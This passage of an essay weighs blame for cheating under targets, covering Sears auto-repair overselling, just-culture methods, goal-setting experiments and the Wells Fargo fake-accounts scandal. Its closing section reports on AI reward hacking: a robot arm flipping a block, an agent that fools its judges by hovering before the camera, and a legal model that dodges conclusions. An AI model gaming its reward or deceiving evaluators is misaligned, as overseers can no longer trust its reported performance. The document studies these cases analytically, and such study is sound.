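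It also matters how real the threat of dismissal was, and the evidence is unclear. Swart said that staff could be dismissed if their sales fell "80% below" the store average. If the average was $147 an hour, the threshold was just under $30, which the adviser in the example could beat with honest sales alone. If Swart meant below 80% of the average, the threshold was about $118, and the adviser's $100 an hour in honest sales would put his job at risk. Either way, the threshold rose with colleagues' sales, so each unneeded repair they sold made it harder for an honest adviser to keep up. State investigators also said that staff who missed quotas faced lesser threats, such as undesirable schedules or moves to lower-paid work.

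On this evidence, the pressure reduces the adviser's blame but does not remove it. It could reduce it considerably for someone supporting a family who sells a few unneeded repairs while looking for another job. It reduces it less as time passes, because each month gives the adviser another chance to ask for a transfer, find other work or call the state. It reduces it least for an adviser who is already safe from dismissal and oversells for the commission. A union official put that commission at 3% or 6%, which is $6.69 or $13.38 on a $223 repair.

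### The designer's own wrong

Blaming the adviser does not clear the people who set his quota. Steven Kerr's 1975 paper, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, collected cases in which organisations paid for conduct they claimed not to want. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward research. Kerr blamed this partly on managers' preference for simple, objective measures and easily visible behaviour. Sears hoped for honest advice but rewarded the sale of springs, so an adviser who told a customer that her springs were fine earned nothing for it.

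But folly is not necessarily a moral wrong. A manager who could not have foreseen the overselling made a mistake, while one who should have foreseen it was negligent. Kerr also noted that the people handing out the rewards may be getting the behaviour they want and only claim otherwise.

Sears's managers arguably should have foreseen the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Companies Rethink Sales Incentives in Wake of Sears Case* (1992) reports that Kmart, another large retailer, had abolished commissions for its automotive workers several years earlier because it was worried about overselling. Complaints against Sears had risen by 50% over three years, and state officials said the rise coincided with the change in pay. The officials also told Sears about their investigation in January 1992, so its managers had been warned by then at the latest. When agents returned in March, seven of their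 ten cars still received unnecessary repairs, although the average overpayment had fallen to $100.

In their defence, commissions were common in the repair trade, and an industry consultant said that mechanics who earn them tend to work faster than those on hourly pay. He thought the danger came from adding quotas and prizes. Sears used both, giving some winning staff baseball tickets and flying the managers of top-selling departments to the Indianapolis 500 motor race. If its goals really were easy to attain, Sears did not set a target that nobody could meet honestly, but it still faces the lesser charge of rewarding sales without checking them.

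Ruth Grant's *Strings Attached* (2012) explains why a bad incentive can be wrong even when nobody exploits it. Grant treats incentives as a form of power and asks whether the purpose is legitimate, whether people can respond voluntarily, and how the incentive affects their character. Selling repairs is a legitimate purpose, but people can respond less freely to a quota backed by dismissal than to a bonus. The quota's effect on character is harder to defend. The Orange County adviser who "couldn't stomach the pressure to sell" suffered from the quota before he left, whether or not any customer complained.

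Managers often reply that they never told anybody to lie, and that the adviser freely chose to. Someone else's later choice does sometimes reduce the responsibility of the person who acted first. If someone lights a fuse that goes out, and a passer-by relights it out of a private grudge, the first person is less responsible for the explosion. The passer-by's act, like a bolt of lightning, was a departure from the normal course of events. Overselling by someone who is paid and pressed to sell is much closer to the normal course of events, so the manager cannot treat it as a freak accident.

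The people who set an incentive do something worse when they praise the results and then punish the employees who produced them. The telephone company GTE suspended 20 employees in 1992 for allegedly selling customers unwanted services. One was a salesman who had won the company's President's Quality Award and trained other staff in his methods. He could be to blame for the sales and still have a fair complaint against GTE.

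### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Even if the managers are this much at fault, the adviser may be no less to blame. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that it is a mistake to treat blame as a pie, in which a bigger slice for one person leaves less for another. Philosophers now call this the pie fallacy. On this view, how responsible someone is for an outcome depends on facts about that person and his connection with the outcome, such as what he did, what he knew and how much control he had, and finding someone else at fault does not change those facts.

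Pressure reduces the adviser's blame, whoever or whatever caused it. Suppose that a self-employed mechanic must bring in $147 an hour to keep up the loan payments on his garage, and sells customers new springs that their cars don't need because he is afraid of losing the garage. Nobody has wronged him, but he has as much to lose as the adviser and deserves about as much sympathy. If the manager also told the adviser that replacing sound springs was good maintenance, that would reduce the adviser's blame further, by changing what he knew.

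Philosophers who reject the pie still disagree about joint causes. If two gunmen fire at once and either bullet would have killed the victim, each seems as responsible for the death as a lone killer. If it took both bullets, some say that each gunman is only partly responsible, since his shot only partly caused the death. Zimmerman disagreed, arguing that every cause depends on other conditions. The quota and the adviser's sales pitch resemble the case where it took both bullets. But even if that makes the adviser only partly responsible for the customer's loss, he may deserve as much blame as if he were fully responsible, just as a gunman does if he believed his own bullet was enough.

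Responsibility is harder to assign in large organisations because so many people contribute. Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. He rejected both holding whoever is at the top responsible for everything and holding the whole group responsible collectively, because neither approach looks at what individuals did. He asked instead whether each person contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. At Sears, that means asking about the adviser, the mechanics who fitted the springs, the store managers who tracked the sales, and the regional managers who, according to the state, required the quotas. A mechanic who saw only the work order may not have known that the customer had been misled.

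The money owed to a victim, unlike blame, is a fixed sum. If a customer paid $223 for unneeded springs, then once somebody refunds the $223, nobody else owes her a second refund. Suppose a court makes Sears pay 80% of the bill and the adviser 20%. Sears pays $178.40 and the adviser $44.60. The self-employed mechanic, who did the same thing under the same pressure, pays the full $223. The adviser pays less because he has someone to split the bill with, so his smaller bill doesn't show that he is only a fifth as guilty. Many legal systems let the victim collect the whole amount from any one wrongdoer, who can then seek a contribution from the others, so the shares don't have to be settled before she is repaid.

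A regulator can fine a company without reducing what an employee deserves, but it has limited time and tends to pursue whoever is easiest to reach. In California, that was Sears. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sears to Repair Image With $46 Million in Coupons* (1992), the company agreed to distribute up to $46.6 million in coupons, and the state put its 72 auto centres there on three years' probation. This was a sensible way to compensate customers and change the pay system, but it did not establish how much any adviser was to blame.

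### Just culture and the substitution test

Airlines and hospitals regularly have to decide when to discipline someone for a harmful act committed within a faulty system. Many draw on the British psychologist James Reason, whose work on accidents helped inspire the "no blame" approach to medical error. Reason thought a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable". Wachter (2012), in *Personal accountability in healthcare*, quotes his alternative, a "just culture", in which people trust the organisation enough to report safety problems but also know what conduct it considers unacceptable.

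Reason set out a series of questions for finding that line. The early ones ask whether the person meant to cause harm and whether drugs or alcohol were involved. The later ones, which appear in a guide from Vietnam Airlines, ask whether the system promoted or discouraged a deliberate violation, or whether the violation had become part of "local working practices". The substitution test asks whether an equally motivated, competent and qualified person could have made the same error in similar circumstances. A yes suggests that the person who made it is probably blameless. The last question is whether the person has done such things before. A yes may point to a need for training and does not presume guilt.

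How much blame the adviser deserves depends on where the questioner stops. He deliberately broke the rule against deceiving customers, but the system encouraged him to. He also seems to pass the substitution test, since there were 35 overcharges in 38 visits and a comparable adviser would probably have done the same, unless the cars really did fool the staff. However, David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, reserves blame for "reckless" conduct, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The adviser went further, because he knew that the customer would lose money.

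Reason's opening question resolves much of the conflict. These methods are for people such as a nurse who skips a check to save time, where any harm to a patient is a side effect she hopes to avoid. The adviser needs the customer to pay for the springs, because the payment counts towards his quota. He may not wish the customer ill, but her loss is the means to his end. His conduct is therefore much closer to intended harm than to error, and the substitution test, a later step that asks about errors, cannot clear him. The test is still useful evidence of how hard it was to act well, and so of mitigation.

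Another weakness of the substitution test is that its result depends on who counts as comparable. Peter Pronovost, a patient-safety specialist at Johns Hopkins, wrote in the Armstrong Institute's *Health care needs greater accountability, not excuses* (2011) that some units in his hospital had 30% hand-hygiene compliance while others had 100%. A doctor in a 30% unit who does not wash his hands passes the test when compared with his own unit and fails it when compared with a unit at 100%. Similarly, an adviser at Sears who oversold looks ordinary beside his colleagues and much worse beside advisers elsewhere who did not. The test is meant to hold the circumstances fixed, which favours comparing him with his colleagues, but a shared bad habit can then excuse everybody who has it.

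These methods can be applied to more than one person. Hospitals also use the Incident Decision Tree, a version produced by Britain's National Patient Safety Agency, and in a booklet the Alexandria Patient Safety Alliance tells users to work through the tree separately for each individual involved. UMMS (2020), a hospital flow chart, has managers look for system failure even when they have classed the act as reckless. Both practices fit the view that blaming one person need not reduce the blame on another. The Sears manager who set the quota would face the same questions. He probably did not intend harm, but he would have trouble passing the substitution test, because Kmart's managers had faced a similar choice and dropped commissions.

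By 2009 some doctors thought that hospitals were using the system as an excuse. Wachter and Pronovost argued in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009) that "no blame" suited most errors but not the habitual refusal to follow reasonable safety rules. Their main example was hand-washing. Wachter wrote in The Health Care Blog's *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (2009) that compliance at most hospitals was between 30% and 70%, even with gel dispensers every two feet in the corridors. He said his hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his dictated notes but would do nothing if he failed to clean his hands for five years.

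Their article set six conditions for an accountability approach rather than proposing to punish everyone straight away. These conditions can be applied to the adviser both under the quota and after Sears changed its pay.

| Condition | Under the quota | After the changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The problem is important | Yes | Yes |
| Strong evidence shows that the practice prevents harm | Yes, since honest advice spares customers the cost | Yes |
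| Staff have learned about the practice and the evidence | Doubtful, as Sears had left the limits of preventive maintenance vague | Only if Sears made them clear |
| The system makes the practice easy to follow | No, because honest advice could cost an adviser his job | Much easier, without commissions and quotas |
| Staff understand what they will answer for | Mostly the sales figures | Only if Sears told them |
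| A fair and transparent audit exists | No, Sears tracked sales | Possible, once Sears began unannounced checks |

Sears could not fairly discipline the adviser while the quota was in place. This does not reduce the adviser's blame, because a customer he deceived can still resent the deception. If he sold unneeded springs after the changes, when the limits were clear and his job no longer depended on sales, Sears could fairly discipline him, and he would have lost his main mitigation.

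The replies to the 2009 article questioned whether punishment works. In a letter, Dekker and Hugh (2010) described a two-year study of a large facility in which penalties encouraged people to hide undesirable behaviour instead of deterring it, and intervention by peers worked better. They also asked who would have the authority to draw the line between blameworthy and blameless acts. Harry Peled, a doctor, pointed out that experts had pressed hospitals to keep the blood sugar of critically ill patients within a tight range, until a trial found that doing so caused extra deaths. Penalties for resisting that advice would have fallen on doctors who were right.

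Wachter and Pronovost agreed that hospitals should enforce very few rules with penalties, and they excluded blood-sugar control for the time being. They conceded that colleagues are reluctant to report each other when it could lead to penalties, but recommended better auditing, such as video and secret observers, rather than giving up on accountability.

Their answer works better for hand-washing than for car repair. A camera can record whether a doctor used the gel, but it can't show whether an adviser believed a set of springs was worn. If Sears had punished overselling while keeping the quota, the adviser could have kept selling the springs and called them preventive maintenance. The state's agents caught the overselling because they knew each car's condition before they took it in.

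## Whether targets or people explain the cheating: experiments and Wells Fargo

Deming wrote that anybody will meet the quota they are given, while the case against the Sears adviser rested on the assumption that he could have refused to cheat. Each view depends partly on how people behave under targets. Experiments can test whether a target makes cheating more common, and studies of large groups can show how much people differ under the same target. There is also a detailed record of the fake accounts at Wells Fargo, which covers more than a decade.

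### Goals in the laboratory

The best-known experiment appears in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), by Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma. Students made words from sets of letters over several rounds and scored their own work. The researchers divided them at random into three groups. They told one to do its best, gave another a difficult target for each round, and gave the third the same target plus cash for reaching it. Students could claim words they had not made, but the researchers could check afterwards.

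Students who missed a target overstated their scores more often than students who were only told to do their best, whether or not the target came with cash. Targets were assigned at random, so the groups should have been about equally honest to begin with, and the target probably caused the difference. The Sears records can't support the same conclusion because people who take commission jobs may differ from people who don't.

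Overstating was most common among students who had only just missed the target. Suppose the target were ten words. A student with nine would need to claim one false word, while a student with four would need six. The smaller lie is easier to excuse and less likely to look odd. English ambulance staff similarly "corrected" response times that had run slightly over eight minutes.

A target can therefore raise the rate of cheating even without a bonus, though some of the students who missed their targets reported honestly. The students also had no job to lose and no customer to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show how much a sales quota would raise cheating in a shop or a bank.

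### The "Goals Gone Wild" dispute

Hundreds of experiments have found that specific, challenging goals improve performance more than telling people to do their best. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham built much of that research. In 2009 Ordóñez and colleagues accepted in *Goals Gone Wild* that goals improve performance, but argued that managers should treat them like a prescription drug, with careful dosing and a warning label. Their evidence on cheating came from the 2004 experiment and from scandals such as the one at Miniscribe, a disk-drive maker whose employees shipped bricks to customers to meet delivery targets. They also listed lax oversight, financial incentives and a weak commitment to ethics as catalysts.

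Locke and Latham replied in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* that the case against goal setting rested largely on anecdotes. They wrote of the 2004 experiment, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?"

Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009). They conceded that the finding was not typical and said that this was their point. Most goal experiments use tasks on which nobody can cheat, so they could not have found cheating however common it might be elsewhere. They compared the anecdotes to early reports of heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck kept selling until 2004.

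The rejoinder is right about the older experiments. If two hundred studies gave participants no chance to cheat, the absence of cheating in them is not evidence about the effect of goals. Locke and Latham therefore could not treat the rarity of the finding as a sign that the problem is small. Their objection to the scandals was stronger, because their critics had picked cases in which something went wrong. To study the effect of goals in companies, a researcher would also need some that set hard goals without a scandal and some that had a scandal without hard goals. One of the rejoinder's new examples, General Motors' pursuit of a 29% market share, involved bad business decisions but no cheating. The Vioxx comparison justifies caution and more research, which is most of what the critics asked for, but it doesn't show that goals usually do more harm than good.

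Later experiments have supported the link. In *The Dark Side of Consecutive High Performance Goals* (2014), David Welsh and Lisa Ordóñez gave people high, low, rising or falling goals over several rounds, or told them to do their best. They found more cheating among people given high goals round after round, and attributed it to exhausted self-control. That explanation is doubtful, because a 2016 replication across 23 laboratories found almost no sign that exerting self-control uses it up.

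Two reviews from 2019 examined dishonesty more broadly. In many of the studies they cover, people roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. Nobody can tell whether a given person lied, but too many sixes across a group show that some people did. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With a six-sided die, that means an average report of about 4.1, compared with 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone claimed a six. In *The Truth About Lies*, Philipp Gerlach, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ralph Hertwig pooled 565 experiments and found that dishonesty depended both on the situation, including the size of the reward, and on the person, including age. They also found signs that journals favour striking results.

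These reviews cover lying for money, so they don't show how large the effect of a goal is. They do count against Deming's "anybody", since many people tell the truth even when a lie would earn them money and nobody could catch them.

### Different people under the same incentive

Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño reviewed three decades of research on unethical choices at work in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), and found that the person, the issue at hand and the organisation all matter. People make less ethical choices when they are readier to manipulate others, when they think the harm will be small, or when they work in organisations where everyone looks after themselves. Having a code of conduct made no detectable difference by itself, but enforcing one did.

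Such results can't settle how much responsibility belongs to individuals and how much to their workplace, because the share attributed to each cause depends on how much it varied among the people studied. If 200 workers at a firm have the same quota and 20 of them cheat, the quota cannot explain why those 20 cheated and the other 180 did not. The difference must come from the workers or their particular circumstances. But if only 2 of 200 workers cheat at a similar firm with no quota, the quota accounts for 18 of the 20 cheats at the first firm. A researcher who studied only the first firm would conclude that character was the main cause of cheating, while one who compared the two firms would conclude that it was the quota, and both would be right about the comparison they had made.

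In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for Chicago classrooms where teachers or administrators had tampered with standardized tests. The signs included a sudden jump in scores that vanished the next year and unlikely patterns in the answers, such as the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and found that its frequency responded strongly to quite small changes in incentives. After the city raised the stakes of the tests in 1996, cheating increased in low-achieving classrooms.

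So the incentive affected how much cheating there was, but the method found no serious cheating in about 95% of classrooms. The low rate of cheating is some evidence against a teacher who says that anybody would have done it. But the rate is a minimum, because the method can miss a teacher who changes only a few answers. It is also an average over all classrooms, including those whose pupils would have done well anyway. If only a fifth of the classrooms were under real threat, and all the cheating happened there, the rate among them would be 20% to 25%. A fair substitution test would compare the teacher with colleagues under that threat.

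Even that rate would matter only for mitigation, as it did for the Sears adviser. Someone among the guilty 5% may have an unusually good excuse, so judging each teacher still requires evidence of what that teacher knew and stood to lose.

### How the sales goals worked at Wells Fargo

Four of Wells Fargo's independent directors and the law firm Shearman & Sterling produced the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The firm interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The report covers the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, which Carrie Tolstedt led from 2007. For most of that time she reported to the chief executive, John Stumpf.

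The division's leaders set targets for the number of products sold, such as checking accounts and credit cards, and usually raised them each year. They called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Frequent reports ranked regions and districts against each other, and a campaign called Jump into January raised the daily targets for a month. After 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to the targets, so an employee who fell short risked a bad review as well as a lost bonus.

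False accounts made the next year's target harder to meet. A branch might sell 1,000 accounts in a year when customers want only 800. If head office asks for 10% growth each year and customers still want 800, the branch has to sell 300 unwanted accounts the next year and 410 the year after that. The first 10% rise in the target increases unwanted accounts by 50%, from 200 to 300. The bank's regional leaders described the problem in much the same way and called the unwanted accounts "junk".

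The bonuses were small. In early 2012 a banker could earn $250 for the quarter by making about nine qualifying sales a day, or $800 by making 13. Over 63 working days, going from nine to 13 meant about 250 more sales for an extra $550, or roughly $2.20 a sale. Bankers' fear of losing their jobs seems likelier to explain a problem on this scale, though people might open a false account for $2.20.

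Workers gamed the quality checks too. The bank tracked the funding rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. At one time a new account needed $100 for the banker to get credit for the sale, so some bankers moved money into new accounts from customers' other accounts, a practice called simulated funding. The bank also surveyed customers by telephone. One branch manager entered false phone numbers and told her staff to do the same, which led to the deletion of at least 192 customers' numbers.

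### What the dismissed employees said

Between January 2011 and March 2016 Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking its sales rules. Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 records of investigations that ended in a dismissal or resignation between 2008 and 2016. Most of the employees admitted misconduct. They often blamed pressure to sell, particularly from branch managers, and rarely mentioned bonuses.

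People who have just lost their jobs have reason to blame their bosses, and the law firm's sample was not random, since it chose cases likely to have affected customers and looked disproportionately at managers. Still, the small bonuses support the same conclusion, as does an internal investigator's 2004 report that staff thought they could not make their goals without gaming the system and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. Direct orders from district managers, one level above the branch, seem to have been uncommon. Employees accused a district manager of explicitly directing misconduct in only nine of the 1,341 records. But employees below the level of branch manager often accused their own branch managers of directing it or giving improper guidance.

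The employees' offences also varied, so it would be a mistake to judge all 5,300 alike. Opening an account without the customer's consent made up 39% of the allegations from 2008 to early 2016. Other employees had claimed credit for a colleague's sale, which cheated only the bank. One branch manager's relatives held 81 accounts, including 24 in the name of her teenage daughter. A branch manager explicitly told another employee to confirm consent only after opening the account. A new recruit might take that for normal procedure, but anyone who forged a customer's signature must have known it was wrong.

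Arizona and California were among the worst states for simulated funding, even after adjusting for the number of staff. The national goals cannot fully explain the regional differences, and local managers probably explain part of them. Pam Conboy, who ran Arizona, took the region from last to first in the sales rankings within two years. She held several calls a day about sales results and told a district manager to aim just above the minimum funding rate of 87.5%, since insisting on fully funded accounts would reduce sales. Tolstedt held her up as a model.

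Such promotion and praise make it harder to separate blame for the target from blame for the people. The directors found that the bank often promoted people who sold a lot, and that these people became inexperienced managers who measured success by sales. In the 12 months to October 2012, staff turnover reached 41%. Some of those who left probably disliked selling this way, although the directors did not establish how many. A target applied for years can therefore change who works under it, as well as how they behave. Managers who moved between branches also took their methods with them. One on the East Coast had learned on the West Coast to tell customers that a debit card "came with" the account.

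### Leaders who blamed individuals

The bank's leaders had reasons to think the problem lay with individual employees. Staff and customer surveys were positive, and the bank dismissed only about 1% of the division's workforce each year for sales violations. Stumpf concluded that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly, and in May 2015 he wrote to a colleague, "This is not systemic." When regional leaders said that the goals were too high, Tolstedt's team suspected them of haggling for easier ones. The suspicion was plausible, because anyone with a target has a reason to call it too high. Soviet factory directors similarly held down their output to keep their targets low.

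But the 1% figure counts only the people the bank caught, and it is an annual rate. With about 100,000 people in the division and around a third of them leaving each year, some 270,000 people would have worked there over the five years, and 5,300 dismissals would be about 2% of them. Even a low rate would not show that the goals played no part, since the Chicago incentives changed the amount of cheating while most classrooms showed no sign of it.

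Leaders also had specific warnings. The investigator's 2004 report recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing sales goals and stop threatening to dismiss people for missing them. Two other banks had dismissed far fewer people after changing their sales incentives. The report went to the chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer, among others, but the directors found no evidence that it went higher. Tolstedt saw the danger anyway, writing to Stumpf that same year that anyone who paid bankers for sales per day alone was "asking for trouble".

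In October 2012 Matthew Raphaelson, who set the goals under Tolstedt, described nearly the same trade-off that the experiments found. He wrote that he kept in mind the investor Charlie Munger's saying that low goals reduce performance and high goals "increase the percentage of cheating". He therefore knew of the risk and accepted it. The Sears managers could be negligent for failing to foresee overselling, and by that standard knowingly accepting the risk is the more serious fault.

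The bank's auditors made a related mistake. They rated its controls "Effective" because investigators were catching violators and the bank was firing them, but they did not ask why there were so many. In Deming's terms, the bank treated a common cause as thousands of special causes.

In May 2015 managers told the board's risk committee that 230 employees had lost their jobs after an investigation that began in Southern California, and that the root cause was intentional misconduct by employees. The bank's investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations across the division in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. An earlier draft had included the 1% figure. According to the directors, it was most likely removed because Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, argued that it was unreliable and Tolstedt backed her. The directors thought the two women probably wanted freedom to deal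 with the problem on their own terms and had not meant to encourage cheating. If so, they are to blame for concealment but not for intending the fraud.

### What the bank's figures can establish

FTI Consulting, a firm that Shearman & Sterling hired, traced how the problem grew and shrank.

| Measure | Early figure | Worst figure | Last figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allegations of sales misconduct per quarter | 288 (spring 2007) | 1,469 (end of 2013) | 958 (early 2016) |
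| Dismissals and resignations per quarter | 61 (spring 2007) | 447 (end of 2013) | 162 (early 2016) |
| Share of new accounts that customers funded | about 90% (2005) | below 80% (2012) | above 95% (2016) |

Wells Fargo's directors thought these figures showed a clear link between the goals and bad behaviour. Misconduct rose while the goals became harder to meet, and it fell after the bank began to ease them. The bank's workforce had grown through its merger with Wachovia, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled between 2007 and 2013.

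The fall is harder to interpret because several things changed at about the same time, any of which could have reduced cheating. The bank lowered its goals modestly for 2013 and again for 2014. The Los Angeles Times published articles on the bank's sales practices in October and December 2013, and the bank then put more effort into monitoring. By the end of 2013 the funding rate counted towards branch bankers' bonuses. Two witnesses said that in about 2013 or 2014 the division's human-resources staff told managers not to dismiss people for missing their goals.

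A newspaper story can also prompt people to report things they had previously ignored, so part of the peak in allegations at the end of 2013 may reflect more reporting rather than more cheating. The account records are less open to this problem. The number of accounts with signs of simulated funding peaked in early 2012 and again, slightly lower, in the third quarter of 2013, just before the first article. It then fell steadily until the data ended in July 2015.

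Simulated funding raises the funding rate, so the rate could have risen without any improvement in sales if bankers had become better at faking deposits. That probably isn't the main explanation, since the rate kept rising while suspected simulated funding was falling.

The figures for allegations and dismissals stop in March 2016, and the bank didn't announce the end of its product sales goals until that September, so none of these figures tests the effect of ending the goals. Much of the recovery had already happened by March. The directors also judged that the goals for 2013 and 2014 were still unachievable, so misconduct began to fall while the targets remained out of reach. That counts against the view that only abolishing the goals could have worked. Fear of dismissal may have mattered more than the size of the target, but closer monitoring would explain the fall equally well.

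The January campaign makes a somewhat better comparison, because the daily targets rose for one month while the staff and the bank stayed the same. In every year from 2008, the funding rate in January was below that year's monthly average. This comparison is also imperfect, because customers may have less money to deposit after Christmas and bankers sometimes held back December accounts to count them in January. With the laboratory evidence, though, it makes it likely that the goals caused a good part of the misconduct, although the figures don't show how large a part.

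### Who paid for it

Almost all the managers who lost their jobs in these investigations were low-level branch supervisors. Between 2011 and 2015 only nine people above the rank of branch manager were dismissed or resigned, the highest two levels above that rank. The board punished senior people only after the scandal became public in September 2016, when the bank agreed to a $185 million settlement with regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney. Fortune's *Wells Fargo Claws Back Millions from Former Executives over Accounts Scandal* (2017) reported that the bank withheld or took back more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders, including $69 million from Stumpf and $67 million from Tolstedt. The board dismissed five senior executives for cause, among them Tolstedt, Raphaelson, Russ Anderson and Conboy.

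The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, brought cases against eleven former executives, eight of whom had settled by March 2023. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* lists fines of $17.5 million for Stumpf, $3.5 million for the general counsel, James Strother, and $1.25 million for the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin. Loughlin was fined even though he had questioned the sales goals in 2012; he wrote in his own 2013 review that he should have pushed harder. The OCC also banned Stumpf and Tolstedt from banking for life. Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and, as Banking Dive reported, received six months of home confinement and three years' probation in 2023.

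The other three contested their cases, and in January 2025 the acting head of the OCC issued final decisions against them. Russ Anderson was ordered to pay $10 million and leave banking. Banking Dive reported fines of $7 million for David Julian and $1.5 million for Paul McLinko, both former audit executives. All three appealed. Julian then settled for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000 (OCC, 2025), a combined total of less than 2% of their original fines. In November 2025 an agreement replaced Russ Anderson's order, according to Reg Report's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order* (2025). She paid the OCC nothing and may work at a bank again if she shows the agreement to its president or chief executive.

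Russ Anderson's lawyers say the OCC finally understood that its case had no merit. The OCC says that all its actions were warranted and that it collected more than $43 million in total. Chris McNeil, the retired judge who first heard the case, speculated that the agency did not expect the federal appeals courts to support it. None of these explanations is a finding about what Russ Anderson did, so her $0 settlement is poor evidence of her innocence, and the original $10 million fine does not prove her guilt. McNeil imagined that dismissed branch workers would find the auditors' settlements "laughable". They would have a fair complaint about unequal treatment, whether or not they were to blame.

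Tim Sloan, who succeeded Stumpf as Wells Fargo's chief executive and left in 2019, sued the bank for roughly $34 million in pay that he said it had wrongly withheld. *Wells Fargo Beats Ex-CEO's $34M Back-Pay Lawsuit* (Hill, 2026) reported in October 2026 that he had lost.

The board judged its own conduct more gently. Its directors conceded that they should have centralized the bank's risk staff earlier, demanded more detailed plans from managers and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt, but they forfeited no pay. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that the board's audit committee had received quarterly reports touching on sales misconduct since at least 2002, and that in 2004 the board had rejected a shareholder's request for a review of executive pay. She also noted that the Los Angeles Times had called the investigation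 a "whitewash" for the directors.

The directors' main defence is that managers misled them, and the 230 figure supports it. Until 2014 nobody had flagged sales practices to them as a major risk, and the relevant numbers appeared among reports on embezzlement and expense fraud. Karp and Gonzalez, in *Lessons Learned from the Wells Fargo Sales Practices Investigation Report*, add that people always judge a board with hindsight. But the inquiry had an obvious weakness, which was that some of the directors running it had their own oversight at issue. Its four directors included Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the risk committee during the years in question, and Stephen Sanger, who had been the lead independent director. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended replacing most of the board, including all four. Shareholders re-elected every director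 that April.

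## The case for blaming an AI's training objective

Wells Fargo's leaders kept the sales goals and blamed the employees who cheated to meet them. AI researchers have often taken the opposite view, attributing a model's cheating to a mistake in the task they had set. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known statement of this view in *Specification gaming*, a post on the website of the AI company DeepMind. They had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming, their name for reward hacking, and they traced such behaviour in reinforcement learning (RL) to "misspecification of the intended task, rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm".

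### The flipped block and Move 37

In one example, designers wanted a robot arm to learn to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face whenever the arm was not touching the block. The arm instead flipped the red block over, so that its bottom face pointed upwards. If the two blocks are equally tall, flipping earns exactly as much reward as stacking and is much easier. A better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily forget one of these conditions.

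The learning algorithm had worked as intended, since its job was to find behaviour that earned reward. A researcher interested only in how good an algorithm is might even welcome the flip as a sign of ingenuity. Krakovna and colleagues compared it with Move 37, which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues placed the two at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, but conceded that there is no objective way to separate the good from the bad. In their account, the outcome depends on whether the specification captures what the designer wants. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins the game still does what the designer wants.

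This view also implies that designers should fix the objective rather than the algorithm. An algorithm that searched less widely might miss the flip, but it might also miss Move 37. Krakovna and colleagues expected good specifications to matter more as algorithms improved, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would overlook.

The post uses "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards given along the way. The racing boat that circled to collect power-ups was exploiting an auxiliary reward. A simulated hand fooled the people judging it by hovering between the camera and the ball it was supposed to grasp. A bug in the simulator let a simulated robot that was learning to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground. In the post's words, the designers' false assumptions in such cases are often "details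 that simply never occurred to the designer".

This definition is so broad that the claim is hard to refute. If the specification includes everything that decides what training reinforces, then any exploit that training reinforces is a misspecification by definition. Deming's 94% had a similar weakness, because he counted anything a whole workforce shared as part of the system. The claim is more informative as a comparison of two repairs. A better algorithm would probably have found the flip sooner, whereas a better reward would have removed the reason for it. But this comparison leaves out the option of repairing the trained model itself, which may carry a habit into tasks with a sound specification.

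The claim is also about causes, so it does not by itself show that any designer deserves blame. By the standard applied to Sears's managers, a designer who could not have foreseen the flipped block made a mistake but was not negligent. Once a public list of 60 similar cases existed, designers could less easily claim they had no warning.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a workshop paper, makes the same diagnosis of a model trained for legal reasoning. The reward depended on surface features of the model's answers and carried no penalty for failing to reach a conclusion, so the model learned to avoid committing itself. Its reward rose but its accuracy did not, and the paper concludes that it "optimised correctly for the wrong objective". The test set had only 84 examples, so the result illustrates the position but is not strong evidence for it.

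### How training spreads an exploit

The sorting exercise showed how one round of training can push a model towards a trick. Over many rounds, this can turn a rare behavior into the usual one.

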